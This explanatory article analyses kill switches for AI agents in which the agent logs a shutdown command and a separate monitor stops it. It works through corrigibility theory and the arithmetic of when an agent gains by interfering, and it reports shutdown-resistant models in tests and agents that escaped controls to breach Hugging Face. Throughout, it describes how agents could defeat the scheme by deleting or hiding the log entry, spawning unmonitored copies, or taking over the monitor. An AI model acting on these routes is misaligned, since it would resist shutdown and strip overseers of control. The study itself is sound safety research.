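# Kill switches built on an agent's log and a separate monitor, and why they can fail

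## Why an agent with a goal resists being shut down

A kill switch stops a machine, usually in an emergency. On most machines, the switch only has to work and be within someone's reach. But an AI system that can plan may treat its own shutdown as a threat to its plan and try to prevent it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and asks whether a machine would have any reason to allow this.

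A log-and-monitor scheme is a kill switch meant for an AI agent that would refuse a direct order to destroy itself. When a self-destruct command arrives, the agent only writes it to a log, and a separate process, the monitor, reads the log and shuts the agent down. The scheme is a thought experiment that combines ideas from AI safety research. The usual explanation for why an agent would refuse comes from decision theory and doesn't assume that the agent is conscious or feels fear.

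### Agents and expected utility

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to the results it expects from them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test of whether a system behaves differently when it is made aware that its actions will have different results. A firm passes because it will set a different price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe fails because it would lie there even if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room.

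A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. It works with an average because it seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability given the action times its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up expected utility theory in a slogan: choose the act with the highest expected utility.

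Suppose a machine's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee. Its utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The machine estimates a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, so its expected utility if it simply sets out is 0.9. It could instead disable its off switch first, but the delay carries a 5% chance of ruining the coffee. Disabling the switch has a higher expected utility, 0.95, so the machine disables it.

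The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is general. The utility function doesn't include survival, and the machine would leave the switch alone if the chance of shutdown were 3% instead of 10%. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) points out that maximising expected utility is an assumption about how an agent picks means, and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

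### The coffee-fetching machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he uses this example against people who propose to solve the problem by leaving human goals such as self-preservation out of the machine. The robot would still have a reason to avoid shutdown without such goals, because death "is not bad per se" but would prevent it from completing its task. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes a longer version from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which applies the same reasoning to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

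Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, had made the argument earlier, using a chess robot as his example. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains it in terms of expected utility. A future in which someone has unplugged the robot contains no chess, so it scores very low, and the robot acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in. A utility function that covers only chess also puts no negative weight on harming people, so nothing in it counts against harming someone to stop them from unplugging the robot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that some subgoals help with a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney calls self-preservation perhaps the most obvious of these subgoals. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown requests, still cites this reasoning as grounds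 for expecting the problem to be hard.

Russell went further in a 2019 exchange with other AI researchers, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy decision problem in which the agent earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some probability of switching it off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, however small the probability. This is like setting the 5% penalty for interfering to zero in the arithmetic above, so that any chance of shutdown makes interfering the better choice.

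Yann LeCun replied, in the copy of the thread on the blog Parlons Futur, that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. He is right about a single cup, because after delivery the utility is 1 whatever happens next. But the robot still has a reason to resist shutdown before it delivers the coffee, and a robot whose job is to keep an office in coffee indefinitely always has that reason.

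### Which systems the argument covers

Plenty of programs have goals of a sort and still stop when someone presses a button. They are not counterexamples, because a goal alone doesn't give a program a reason to resist. The coffee machine also needed an estimate of the chance of shutdown and an available action that changes that chance. If it had put the chance of shutdown at zero, disabling the switch would have added a 5% risk to the coffee for no gain. If no available action changed the chance, it would have had no way to resist.

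In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) compares MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, with an imaginary agent called "Robot". MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them if it did, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. Robot knows about shutdown and can interfere with it, so whether it stops also depends on its own goals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) similarly write in *Corrigibility* that programming a simple agent to stop at the press of a button is straightforward, and that problems arise only when the agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating its programmers, or building new agents that lack the button.

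Another limit of the utility-function model is that developers of present-day AI systems do not write a utility function and install it. Training produces the systems' behaviour, and the goals behind it (if "goals" is the right word) are hard to identify. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the utility-function version to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope. Somebody who can't solve the exercise will probably do no better with a real slope. That seems a fair reason to study the simplified version, but it doesn't show how closely any particular system resembles it.

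### From a reason to a prediction

Several philosophers accept that staying switched on would be useful for most goals and deny that most agents will therefore fight to stay on. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but getting there costs too much time and might fail. Likewise, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for detours that keep the customer waiting. Gallow then models an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that we shouldn't give better than even odds to its making choices that promote its own survival. (Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, which may overlap with survival in particular decisions.)

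Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises the related objection that agents have more than one goal. Money would serve many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. So even if self-preservation helps with one of an agent's goals, it may work against the agent's goals as a whole. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies this to shutdown, arguing that an agent that gives enough weight to human preferences might accept a shutdown that sets back its other projects.

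On the other side, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) set out to show formally that most reward functions, in a technical sense of "most", favour keeping options open, and shutdown removes nearly all of them. Tarsney objects that theorems like these rest on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings, but still finds some truth in the general claim.

Thornley asks when a preference about shutdown leads an agent to act on it. In this model, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. The choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is or isn't pressed. Given some further conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. The result applies to a wider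 class of agents than expected-utility maximisers. One of the conditions, as Thorstad sets them out, is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, so the theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that objected to the tampering itself.

The objections weaken the forecast that almost any advanced agent will resist shutdown, and they weaken the forecast of catastrophe, Thorstad's main target, even more. They do much less to reassure the designer of a kill switch, who has to plan for an agent that does resist, even if such agents turn out to be uncommon. The coffee arithmetic shows that an agent will resist if shutdown would frustrate its goal, it has an easy way to interfere, and its utility function gives no weight to obeying. The objections are most useful for drawing attention to the last condition, because if other goals can outweigh staying on, perhaps a developer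 can supply one that reliably does.

### Corrigibility and its five requirements

Soares and colleagues introduced the word "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by its developers. A corrigible agent also does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates other systems. The definition is deliberately broad because the coffee argument also applies to changes of goal. A machine with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to resist being reprogrammed to fetch tea, since it would then stop fetching coffee.

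To get something small enough to analyse, the 2015 paper concentrates on shutdown. In its model the agent acts once, the programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which and acts again. The programmers have a first attempt at a utility function for the agent's normal work, which they regard as possibly flawed, and a second utility function that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the result, which in terms of a general shutdown command come to this:

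1. The agent must have an incentive to stop when it receives the command.
2. It must have no incentive to prevent the command.
3. It must have no incentive to cause the command, whether by issuing it or by getting someone else to.
4. It must have an incentive to build successors (copies, new versions or subordinate programs) only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it must pursue its normal goal.

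The third requirement addresses the worry that an agent that values shutdown highly but can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it. The paper proves that scoring shutdown too low rewards the agent for preventing the press, which violates requirement 2, while scoring it too high rewards the agent for causing one, which violates requirement 3. Thorstad drops the third requirement, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

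The fourth requirement matters for any kill switch that works by ending a process, because stopping the original achieves little if a copy without the switch is running somewhere else. The fifth is needed because a machine that never does anything would not violate the other four. Thornley also gives a practical reason for the fifth. If the only agents anyone can make safe to shut down are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that are not safe to shut down.

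Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five criteria. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites further criteria from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. They say the agent should keep a human well enough informed to request shutdown when it would help, and the shutdown itself should do no harm.

All of these requirements concern the agent's incentives. The alternative is to leave those incentives alone and block the agent's ways of acting on them. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". The log-and-monitor scheme takes this alternative approach, leaving the agent's utility function unchanged and moving the power to stop the agent outside the agent itself.

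## How the scheme works and why a designer would choose it

The simplest way to let an operator stop a program for good is to write a self-destruct function into it. When the program receives the operator's command, the function ends the program's process or deletes its files. This works well for most programs, but it could fail if the program is an agent that can edit its own code. The log-and-monitor scheme is a response to that possible failure.

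### Why a built-in self-destruct function might not last

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online encyclopedia, considers an agent with a goal such as making paperclips. Suppose its programmers write code that suits this goal and states it explicitly. The agent has no reason to change the code, because the code already serves the goal. The programmers then add a shutdown function. The agent still searches for ways to make more paperclips, and if it correctly predicts what the function will do, it will find that deleting the function leads to more paperclips. So it deletes the function, and it might try to hide the deletion.

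The coffee machine reasons the same way about its off switch, but here editing a few lines of code might take almost no effort, so even a tiny chance of a self-destruct command would make the edit worthwhile. A hidden deletion is also worse for the operator than an open refusal, because the operator would go on relying on a function that no longer exists.

The argument only covers agents that understand what the function does and can change their code. A designer could try to keep the code out of the agent's reach, for example with specialised hardware, as a reader suggests in the comments on *The subagent problem is really hard*, a forum post by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong. According to the reply, this is possible but is "another failure point", because the AI might learn about itself by watching how it runs, and once one AI exists there will be plenty of tools for building others.

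Arbital's preferred remedy is to change the goal along with the code. The result, P\*, has a utility function under which the agent would keep the shutdown function, or write one if it found none. This corrigibility approach needs a score for shutdown that is neither too low nor too high. A designer who can't find such a score may prefer to leave the goal unchanged and remove self-destruction from the agent's control.

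### The four steps

Suppose an agent runs the coffee machine in an office and its operator wants to stop it for good. Under the log-and-monitor scheme, this happens as follows:

1. The operator sends the self-destruct command. The operator has to know that something is wrong and needs a channel that reaches the agent.
2. The agent writes an entry in a log to record the command. It has to recognise the command and be able to add a line to the log. It does nothing else about the command and goes on making coffee.
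3. The monitor reads the entry and decides whether to trigger the cut-off. It has to know what a genuine entry looks like and which agent the entry concerns.
4. The cut-off stops the agent, for example by ending its process or removing its power. It has to cover everything that needs to stop, and it has to work without the agent's help.

The operator has the difficult job of deciding when to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a human "vigilant" if they request shutdown whenever stopping the agent has a higher expected value than letting it proceed. Someone who always requested shutdown would count as vigilant but would get no use from the agent. An operator who knows more about what the agent will do can be vigilant with fewer unnecessary requests. Carey and Everitt also describe a loophole in which an agent could make itself so indispensable that stopping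 it would do serious damage, so even a vigilant operator need not request shutdown. A log and a monitor don't help with either problem, because they are used only after the operator has decided.

Steps 2 and 3 depend mostly on permissions. The agent has to be able to write to the log, but the log is of little use if the agent can also erase or alter its entries. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a similar separation for laboratories that test AI agents. In Lu's design, the monitor collects records of the agents' actions through a one-way channel, and the agents can't alter the records or the shutdown controls. The monitor can be far simpler than the agent it watches. Lu points out that checking whether a process is still running doesn't require solving the process's task, though some safety properties are much harder to check.

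At step 4, someone has to decide what "stopped" means. Soares and colleagues say this is easy for an agent that runs on a single computer and has had little contact with the outside world, since it can save its state to disk and turn off the power. But if the agent has started putting up a building, letting go of its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and taking down what it has built might require parts of the agent to stay active for days. An external cut-off that just ends the process always stops the agent abruptly, even in cases like this.

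The agent may also have handed work to other agents or scheduled tasks for later. Lu's shutdown controller therefore keeps its own records of what each agent has started, and uses those records to cancel the tasks and withdraw the permissions they rely on. It can't undo effects that have already reached somebody else's systems.

Sending the shutdown command through the agent makes most sense where the agent is the only part of the system that the operator can reach. A person using an AI service over the internet has no access to the computers it runs on, and the owner of a household robot may only be able to talk to it. The log could then carry the command from the conversation to something that can act on it. If the operator can reach the monitor, the operator could give it the order directly and the log entry would be redundant. Carey and Everitt's model allows for this in its "pull the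 plug" case, where the human's command shuts the agent down immediately, whatever the agent decides.

### What the designer hopes to gain

Writing a line to a log is simple enough that programmers can hard-code it in a short routine that runs whenever a command arrives, outside the part of the agent that makes plans. They can then test the routine thousands of times by sending it commands and checking the entries, whereas each proper test of a self-destruct function destroys a copy of the agent. Ryan Carey has made a similar argument for shutdown behaviour that depends only on one small, verified module working correctly.

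Logging also seems to work without the agent wanting to be shut down. The paperclip agent in P′ has a reason to delete its shutdown function because all the function does is stop paperclip production. A routine that adds a line to a file doesn't stop anything, and as long as the agent sees it that way, it has nothing to gain by deleting the routine. This is probably the scheme's main attraction, but it is also the weakest part of the case for it, because the line matters only if something stops the agent after reading it.

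The entry also helps people locate a fault. If the agent keeps running after the operator sends the command, a log entry suggests that the fault is in the monitor or the cut-off. A missing entry suggests that it is in the agent or the channel that should have delivered the command.

Finally, the scheme enforces the stop from outside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to be willing to stop or be persuaded to. This sets it apart from the two families of kill switch in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which tests ways of halting an AI mid-task before any harmful action completes. In the paper's terms, an internal kill switch modifies the agent itself, for example its instructions or trained parameters, while an external one works only through what the agent reads, such as web pages and tool output. The log-and-monitor scheme fits neither description very well. Its logging routine modifies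 the agent, but its cut-off acts directly on the agent's process and would work whatever the agent had read.

Companies have started to build systems that divide the work in a similar way. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), there is no single off switch because powerful AI systems run across many computers. Developers are combining tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents, and shut down the resources agents rely on. MuleSoft, a company owned by the software company Salesforce, offers Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt anything from a single request to a whole company account. It blocks the credentials an agent needs, and the company says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it.

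OpenAI has the system most similar to the log-and-monitor scheme. It overhauled its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An automated monitor reads the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitor is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI told Axios that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI is also putting more computing power into this monitoring so that it can intervene faster, and Axios reports that it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe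 cases.

So a written record, a separate reader and a separate power to stop the agent are all in use already. But OpenAI's monitor looks for signs of trouble in text the model produces anyway, rather than waiting for the model to report that somebody has told it to stop. That text isn't fully reliable, though. Fortune notes that research has found a model's chain of thought doesn't always accurately describe its motives.

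### A guard with a detonator

The idea of a watcher outside the agent dates back at least to Armstrong's 2010 paper *Utility indifference* (not the Arbital article of the same title). Armstrong imagines an AI whose motivations nobody fully understands. People want it to cooperate, but they also want to be able to destroy it before it turns on them if it won't. So they wire it with explosives and have someone keep a finger on the detonator, "ready at the slightest hint of defection".

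Armstrong objects that the guard only adds a step to the AI's plan and doesn't stop the AI from misbehaving. The AI now has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person holding it, which Armstrong thinks would be a slight extra difficulty for an extremely intelligent AI. The AI could also get better at deception, so that the guard never sees a reason to act.

*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum version of the scenario, gives illustrative numbers. An AI that turns on people and ignores the guard has a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives. If it also takes control of the guard, the chance of failure rises to 2%, because a more complicated plan can go wrong in more ways. If the explosives are almost certain to go off when the guard presses the button, ignoring the guard means almost certain destruction, while taking control of the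 guard gives the AI a 98% chance of success. An AI that has decided to turn on people will therefore take control of the guard first.

Armstrong's solution is to adjust the AI's utility function so that it doesn't care whether the explosives go off. One commenter on the forum post objected that the AI would still avoid alarming the guard, who might be able to shut it down another way, such as by calling the power plant. It would therefore look cooperative until it could survive anything people might try.

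In the log-and-monitor scheme, the monitor takes the guard's place and the cut-off replaces the explosives, so Armstrong's objection still applies. An agent that expects the monitor to stop it has a reason to interfere with the monitor, the cut-off or the people who run them. The scheme is weaker than the guard in one respect, because the guard watches the AI's behaviour and can act on anything suspicious, whereas the monitor waits for a line that the agent itself has to write. The AI has to act against the guard to defeat it, but the agent might only need to keep that line out of the log.

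Hard-coding the log entry is meant to rule this out, but the logging routine is part of the agent's code, just as the self-destruct function was. Arbital's argument applies to the routine once the agent can edit that code and realizes that the entry is connected to being stopped. The designer has made the dangerous function look harmless, which helps only if the agent doesn't see what the entry leads to.

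### Recording the command and carrying on

An agent that answers a self-destruct command by writing it to a log could be recording the command and then ignoring it. This is nominal compliance: the agent satisfies the wording of an instruction but defeats its purpose. The log-and-monitor scheme requires only the log entry from the agent and relies on the monitor to carry out the shutdown. If the monitor isn't running, an agent that has followed its instructions perfectly will continue its task.

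Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates the problem with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse uses to fill a cauldron in Disney's *Fantasia*. Suppose Mickey adds a suspend button and changes the broom's goal so that it aims to be suspended whenever the button is on. If his definition of "suspended" has a loophole, the broom could meet the definition while a program it had started kept filling the cauldron. The broom would then count as suspended and still get a full cauldron, which is a good hedge if it isn't sure whether anybody has pressed the button.

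Carey and Everitt have a similar example in a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. When a user asks it to shut down, it might open a new chat window and continue the conversation there. To catch cases like this, their model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. They write H = 0 for a human request to shut down and S = 0 for the outcome in which the agent and any subagents have in fact shut down. An agent is obedient if

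P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

which means that if someone makes the request, shutdown follows with certainty. A log entry doesn't appear anywhere in this condition. An agent that writes a flawless entry and keeps running fails it, and so does one that stops after leaving a subagent at work.

Successors make it easier for an agent to comply in name only, even if they aren't deceptive. An agent might copy itself, including its logging routine, to a computer that no monitor watches. The copy would accurately record every self-destruct command it received, but nobody would read the log. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong calls installing an off button trivial compared with controlling subagents. Even an AI with a motive to shut itself down has no particular reason to shut down its subagents too. Subagents are also hard to forbid, because it is so hard to say what counts as one.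 Armstrong asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate.

Something similar could happen inside a single large system without any overall plan to resist. One part might log the command and prepare to stop, while another part that only keeps a long calculation supplied with computers treats their loss as a fault to repair.

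*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists controls for systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to sub-agents. One is "recursive shutdown", in which the orchestrator signals its sub-agents to stop when it is shut down. This again relies on the agent being stopped. Two other controls don't have that weakness. Time limits make sub-agents shut down automatically if they lose their orchestrator, and caps on their number and resources limit what they can do in the meantime. In a log-and-monitor scheme, a time limit also has the advantage of working even if nobody writes or reads a log entry.

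### Saying "shut down" and shutting down

People on an AI safety forum argued in 2023 about whether an AI's written response to shutdown is evidence of anything. The dispute began with *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia cites an exchange with the language model GPT-4 as an example of an AI being corrigible. The user tells the model that it needs to be shut down so its goals can be adjusted, and asks if that is all right. The model agrees and promises not to resist.

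Wentworth (2023), in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, objects that the user never tried to shut the model down. Someone who wanted to do that would press a reset button or kill the process on the server, not type a sentence about it into a chat window. The model's answer is likewise a sentence about not resisting, which is different from not resisting. Wentworth compares the mistake to gullibility, where a listener treats a person's claim as proof that it is true.

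Wentworth also describes an experiment that would count as evidence. It uses a system that pursues a goal by writing plans in ordinary language and carrying them out with software tools. The experimenter tells the system to be obedient and corrigible, lets it work for a while, and pauses it. The experimenter then adds a note to the system's stored observations saying that the user is trying to shut it down. If the system plans to allow the shutdown and carries out that plan, it has shown some corrigibility. Wentworth adds that the result might not hold for systems built differently, and would not address the most worrying failures, which don't show up in outward behaviour.

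Words are still some evidence about actions, as a later reviewer of the post pointed out. The reviewer ran a small test of this, asking two of Anthropic's Claude models to predict how an unnamed model had behaved in an experiment on resisting changes to its goals. Only one predicted correctly.

A reply to Wentworth matters more for the log-and-monitor scheme. It proposed giving a language model a set of functions it can call, including one described as ending the process and permanently deleting the model. The experimenter tells the model to shut itself down and checks whether it calls that function, which secretly does nothing. The reply argued that many AI products would really shut down this way, because their users have no reset button and no access to the server. Such a product shuts down when the model writes the text of the function call. The reply still recommended a separate hardware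 cut-off wherever possible.

A log entry can work in the same way. Writing "self-destruct command received" helps stop the agent only if a working monitor detects the entry and triggers a working cut-off. The agent's output is the same whether or not these parts work, so a test has to check whether the process ended and whether anything the agent started is still running.

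## Why the agent comes to treat the log entry as a shutdown

An agent that expects a log entry to lead to its shutdown has a reason to avoid writing it, even though the monitor and the cut-off must act before the agent's process ends. Some AI models behaved like this in tests that Thorstad reviews, keeping themselves running after receiving a notice that asking for their next maths problem would now shut them down.

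### When logging pays

The strength of that reason depends on how well the monitor works, as an original illustration with made-up numbers can show. Suppose a self-destruct command has just reached the agent that runs the office coffee machine. To the agent, carrying on is worth V = 10 and shutdown is worth 0. If it writes the entry, shutdown follows with probability r. If it stays silent, the operator may still find another way to stop it, with probability s = 0.2. Staying silent also costs the agent c = 1 in effort. The two options are then worth:

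logging: (1 − r)V

silence: (1 − s)V − c = 8 − 1 = 7

The agent logs only if the first number is at least as high as the second, which works out as

r ≤ s + c/V = 0.3.

The more reliably the monitor acts on log entries, the less reason the agent has to write them. If a neglected monitor acts on only one entry in ten, logging is worth 9 and the agent logs. If the monitor acts on 95 entries in 100, logging is worth 0.5 and the agent stays silent. The agent logs only while r, the share of entries the monitor acts on, is 0.3 or less, but the designer wants r to be close to 1.

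The agent has less to gain from silence if the operator has other ways to stop it. If these raise s to 0.9, the threshold rises to 1, and the agent gains nothing by staying silent even if the monitor is perfect. But an operator who can stop a silent agent nine times out of ten has little need for the log.

The designer could instead raise c by adding a penalty for silence to the utility function. With r at 0.95, c would have to be at least 7.5. Soares and colleagues considered similar penalties, for deceiving programmers or blocking a shutdown button, and found them unsatisfactory. The designer has to define what the penalty forbids, which gives the agent a reason to look for an equally effective action that the definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop its heating coil from burning the bread.

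Thornley adds that a trained aversion to interfering might be strong enough during training but fail later, when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. In the example, a penalty that raises c to 8 is enough to deter the agent when V is 10. If V doubles to 20, the agent gains 15 before costs by staying silent, and the penalty no longer deters it.

More hopefully, the command itself may lower V. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence, because people who ask an agent to stop may have seen a danger that it missed. An agent that cares about the danger should then expect less from carrying on. Thorstad compares this to a dog that drops something disgusting when asked, even though it would rather eat it. In the example, even with r at 0.95, the agent would log if the command convinced it that carrying on was worth less than about 1.3. That seems right for an agent that cares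 what people want and trusts their judgement. But the scheme is meant for an agent that would refuse a direct order, and the command may barely change V for that agent.

### The theorem behind the example

The threshold is a special case of Theorem 1 in the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. That theorem is about a shutdown button, but its proof depends only on how likely each action is to lead to a press and what the agent expects to get after one. The proof therefore still works if we replace "button pressed" with "entry written".

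The theorem compares an ordinary action with an interfering one. The interfering action makes an entry less likely, by some probability δ. It also has a cost, χ, which is how much worse it serves the agent's normal goal when no entry appears. Let p be the probability that no entry appears if the agent takes the ordinary action. Let v be the value of the interfering action when no entry appears, and let h be what the agent expects to get once an entry exists. The expected utility of interfering, minus the expected utility of the ordinary action, is

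δ(v − h) − pχ.

The first term is the gain from the occasions when interfering prevents an entry, so that the agent gets v instead of h. The second is the cost on the occasions when no entry would have appeared anyway. The total is positive whenever

h < v − pχ/δ.

This gives the theorem that for any interfering action like this, however much the agent loses by taking it, there is a value of h low enough to make it the better choice. In the coffee example, an entry is certain if the agent doesn't interfere and impossible if it does, so p = 0 and δ = 1. The agent therefore interferes if h is below 7. Since h is (1 − r) × 10, it falls below 7 when r rises above 0.3, as before.

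In the original paper, the programmers choose h, a score for shutdown. In the log-and-monitor scheme, h depends instead on how often the monitor fails, and a perfect monitor makes it 0. A designer could raise h by compensating the agent for shutdown, which is the idea behind utility indifference. But if the compensation is too high, the paper's Theorem 2 applies, and the agent has a reason to get an entry written even when nobody wants the agent to stop.

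The theorem assumes that the agent has an interfering action available, but doesn't show that any particular agent has one. Soares and colleagues also point out that an action can count as interfering without being manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which could reassure its programmers and make them less likely to press the button.

### An agent that does not know what the entry does

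The r in the example is the agent's own estimate. An agent that puts it at 0.05 will log even if the true figure is 0.95, so a designer might try to keep the agent from finding out what the entry does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists ignorance, where the agent behaves as if shutdown were certain not to happen, as one of three main ways to counter an agent's drive to preserve itself. Its example is Q-learning, a standard training method that values each action as if the agent will always be free to act optimally afterwards.

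Simple ignorance works only if the agent's estimate of r stays at or below 0.3 for as long as the agent runs. Suppose the agent has seen ten entries, one of them followed by a shutdown, and so estimates r at 1 in 10. It then sees three other agents write entries and shut down. Its estimate is now 4 in 13, or about 0.31, which is high enough to keep it from writing an entry. It could learn the same thing faster by reading the monitor's documentation.

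If the designer tests only the logging routine, nothing happens after each entry, and an agent that remembers the tests will conclude that entries are harmless. The designer can find out if the scheme works only by testing the whole chain, but that gives any agent that can see the results a reason to think a shutdown is more likely to follow an entry.

Ignorance also makes the agent less useful. An agent that looks after an office's computers has to know which programs read which files, and the monitor is one of those programs. If the agent doesn't know what the monitor is for, it can't warn anyone that the monitor has broken, and it may start jobs that go wrong if it stops halfway.

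The agent might also break its logging routine by accident. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an "ignorant" agent that doesn't take into account how changes to its own code will affect its later choices. The paper proves that this agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in such a change, so it has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. An agent that doesn't know what its logging routine is for could similarly delete the routine to free memory.

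A "realistic" agent in the same paper does predict the effects of changing its code, and it makes only changes that its current utility function rates as harmless. But it will also resist its designers' attempts to correct that utility function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent with any chance of finding a way to modify itself needs to be able to predict the results. A designer who relies on the agent's ignorance therefore needs it to be unable to make one of the predictions that keep it working properly.

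A more robust version lets the agent know about shutdown but leaves that knowledge out of its planning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that learns a model of the world and then plans in a version of it where its stop button has no effect. The button still works in the real world, but an agent that predicts someone will press it has no direct reason to prevent this, because in the planning version it would carry on afterwards. A designer could similarly have the agent plan as if log entries never stopped anything. Observing shutdowns would then do no harm, because the agent wouldn't use what it had learned from them in its plans.

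The paper describes a failure that remains even though the agent plans as if the stop button did nothing. Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips, and it considers threatening people so that they will help. Its model of people may predict that the threat works better if they can't reach the button, which gives the agent an indirect reason to block it. The paper advises the people and automated systems that oversee the agent to watch for this and press the button first. If they could always do so, the agent would lose the incentive to block it.

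The approach would probably also be harder to use with a separate monitor. In the paper's design, the stop rule is part of the agent's own program, so the designer can leave it out of the version used for planning. A monitor is part of the surroundings the agent learns to predict, so the designer would have to find whatever the agent has learned about the monitor and remove it from the plans without removing anything the agent needs for its job.

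### An agent that values nothing after the entry

Making the agent short-sighted also keeps the entry neutral. If the agent doesn't care what happens after the moment it would write the entry, it loses nothing if the monitor stops it. V is then 0, so logging is worth 0 and silence, which still takes effort, is worth −1. The agent therefore logs even if r is 1.

The agent must stop counting value at that moment whether or not it writes the entry. If it stopped only when it wrote one, it would lose everything it still expected to gain by writing, and it would have as much reason to avoid writing as if the monitor were perfect.

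*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives a simple design for a short-sighted agent, which keeps acting indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead. It never starts a project whose benefits would take more than N steps to arrive, and its overseers can predict its behavior more easily. To keep such an agent from treating the log entry as a shutdown, N steps would have to take less time than the monitor takes to act.

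Training can aim for something similar. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions, an action normally gets credit for reward that arrives later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be in future. The paper proves that this training gives the agent no incentive, when it chooses an action, to control any later state or reward. In one test, a simulated agent earned reward for moving a block while a camera watched. It learned to obstruct the camera and score twice under ordinary training, but not under the short-sighted method.

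An overseer could approve of log entries in the same way, and the training would give the agent no reason to care what the monitor did next. But the overseer has to base this approval on a forecast, not on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues found that the problem could return when approval depended on outcomes. A manager who rated the coffee agent at the end of each day by how much coffee it had served would in effect penalise it for every entry that led to a shutdown.

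Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes only one incentive from training, so the trained agent could still pursue long-term plans for other reasons. They add that the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval. It also won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, which is one reason they didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

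Even an agent that really has a short horizon can still have an incentive to interfere. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines how an AI system's horizon affects its incentive to influence the people who reward it. A shorter horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and leaves less time for the rest to become worthwhile. But fast influence can still be worthwhile, and the paper cites earlier work that found examples of this with a single-step horizon.

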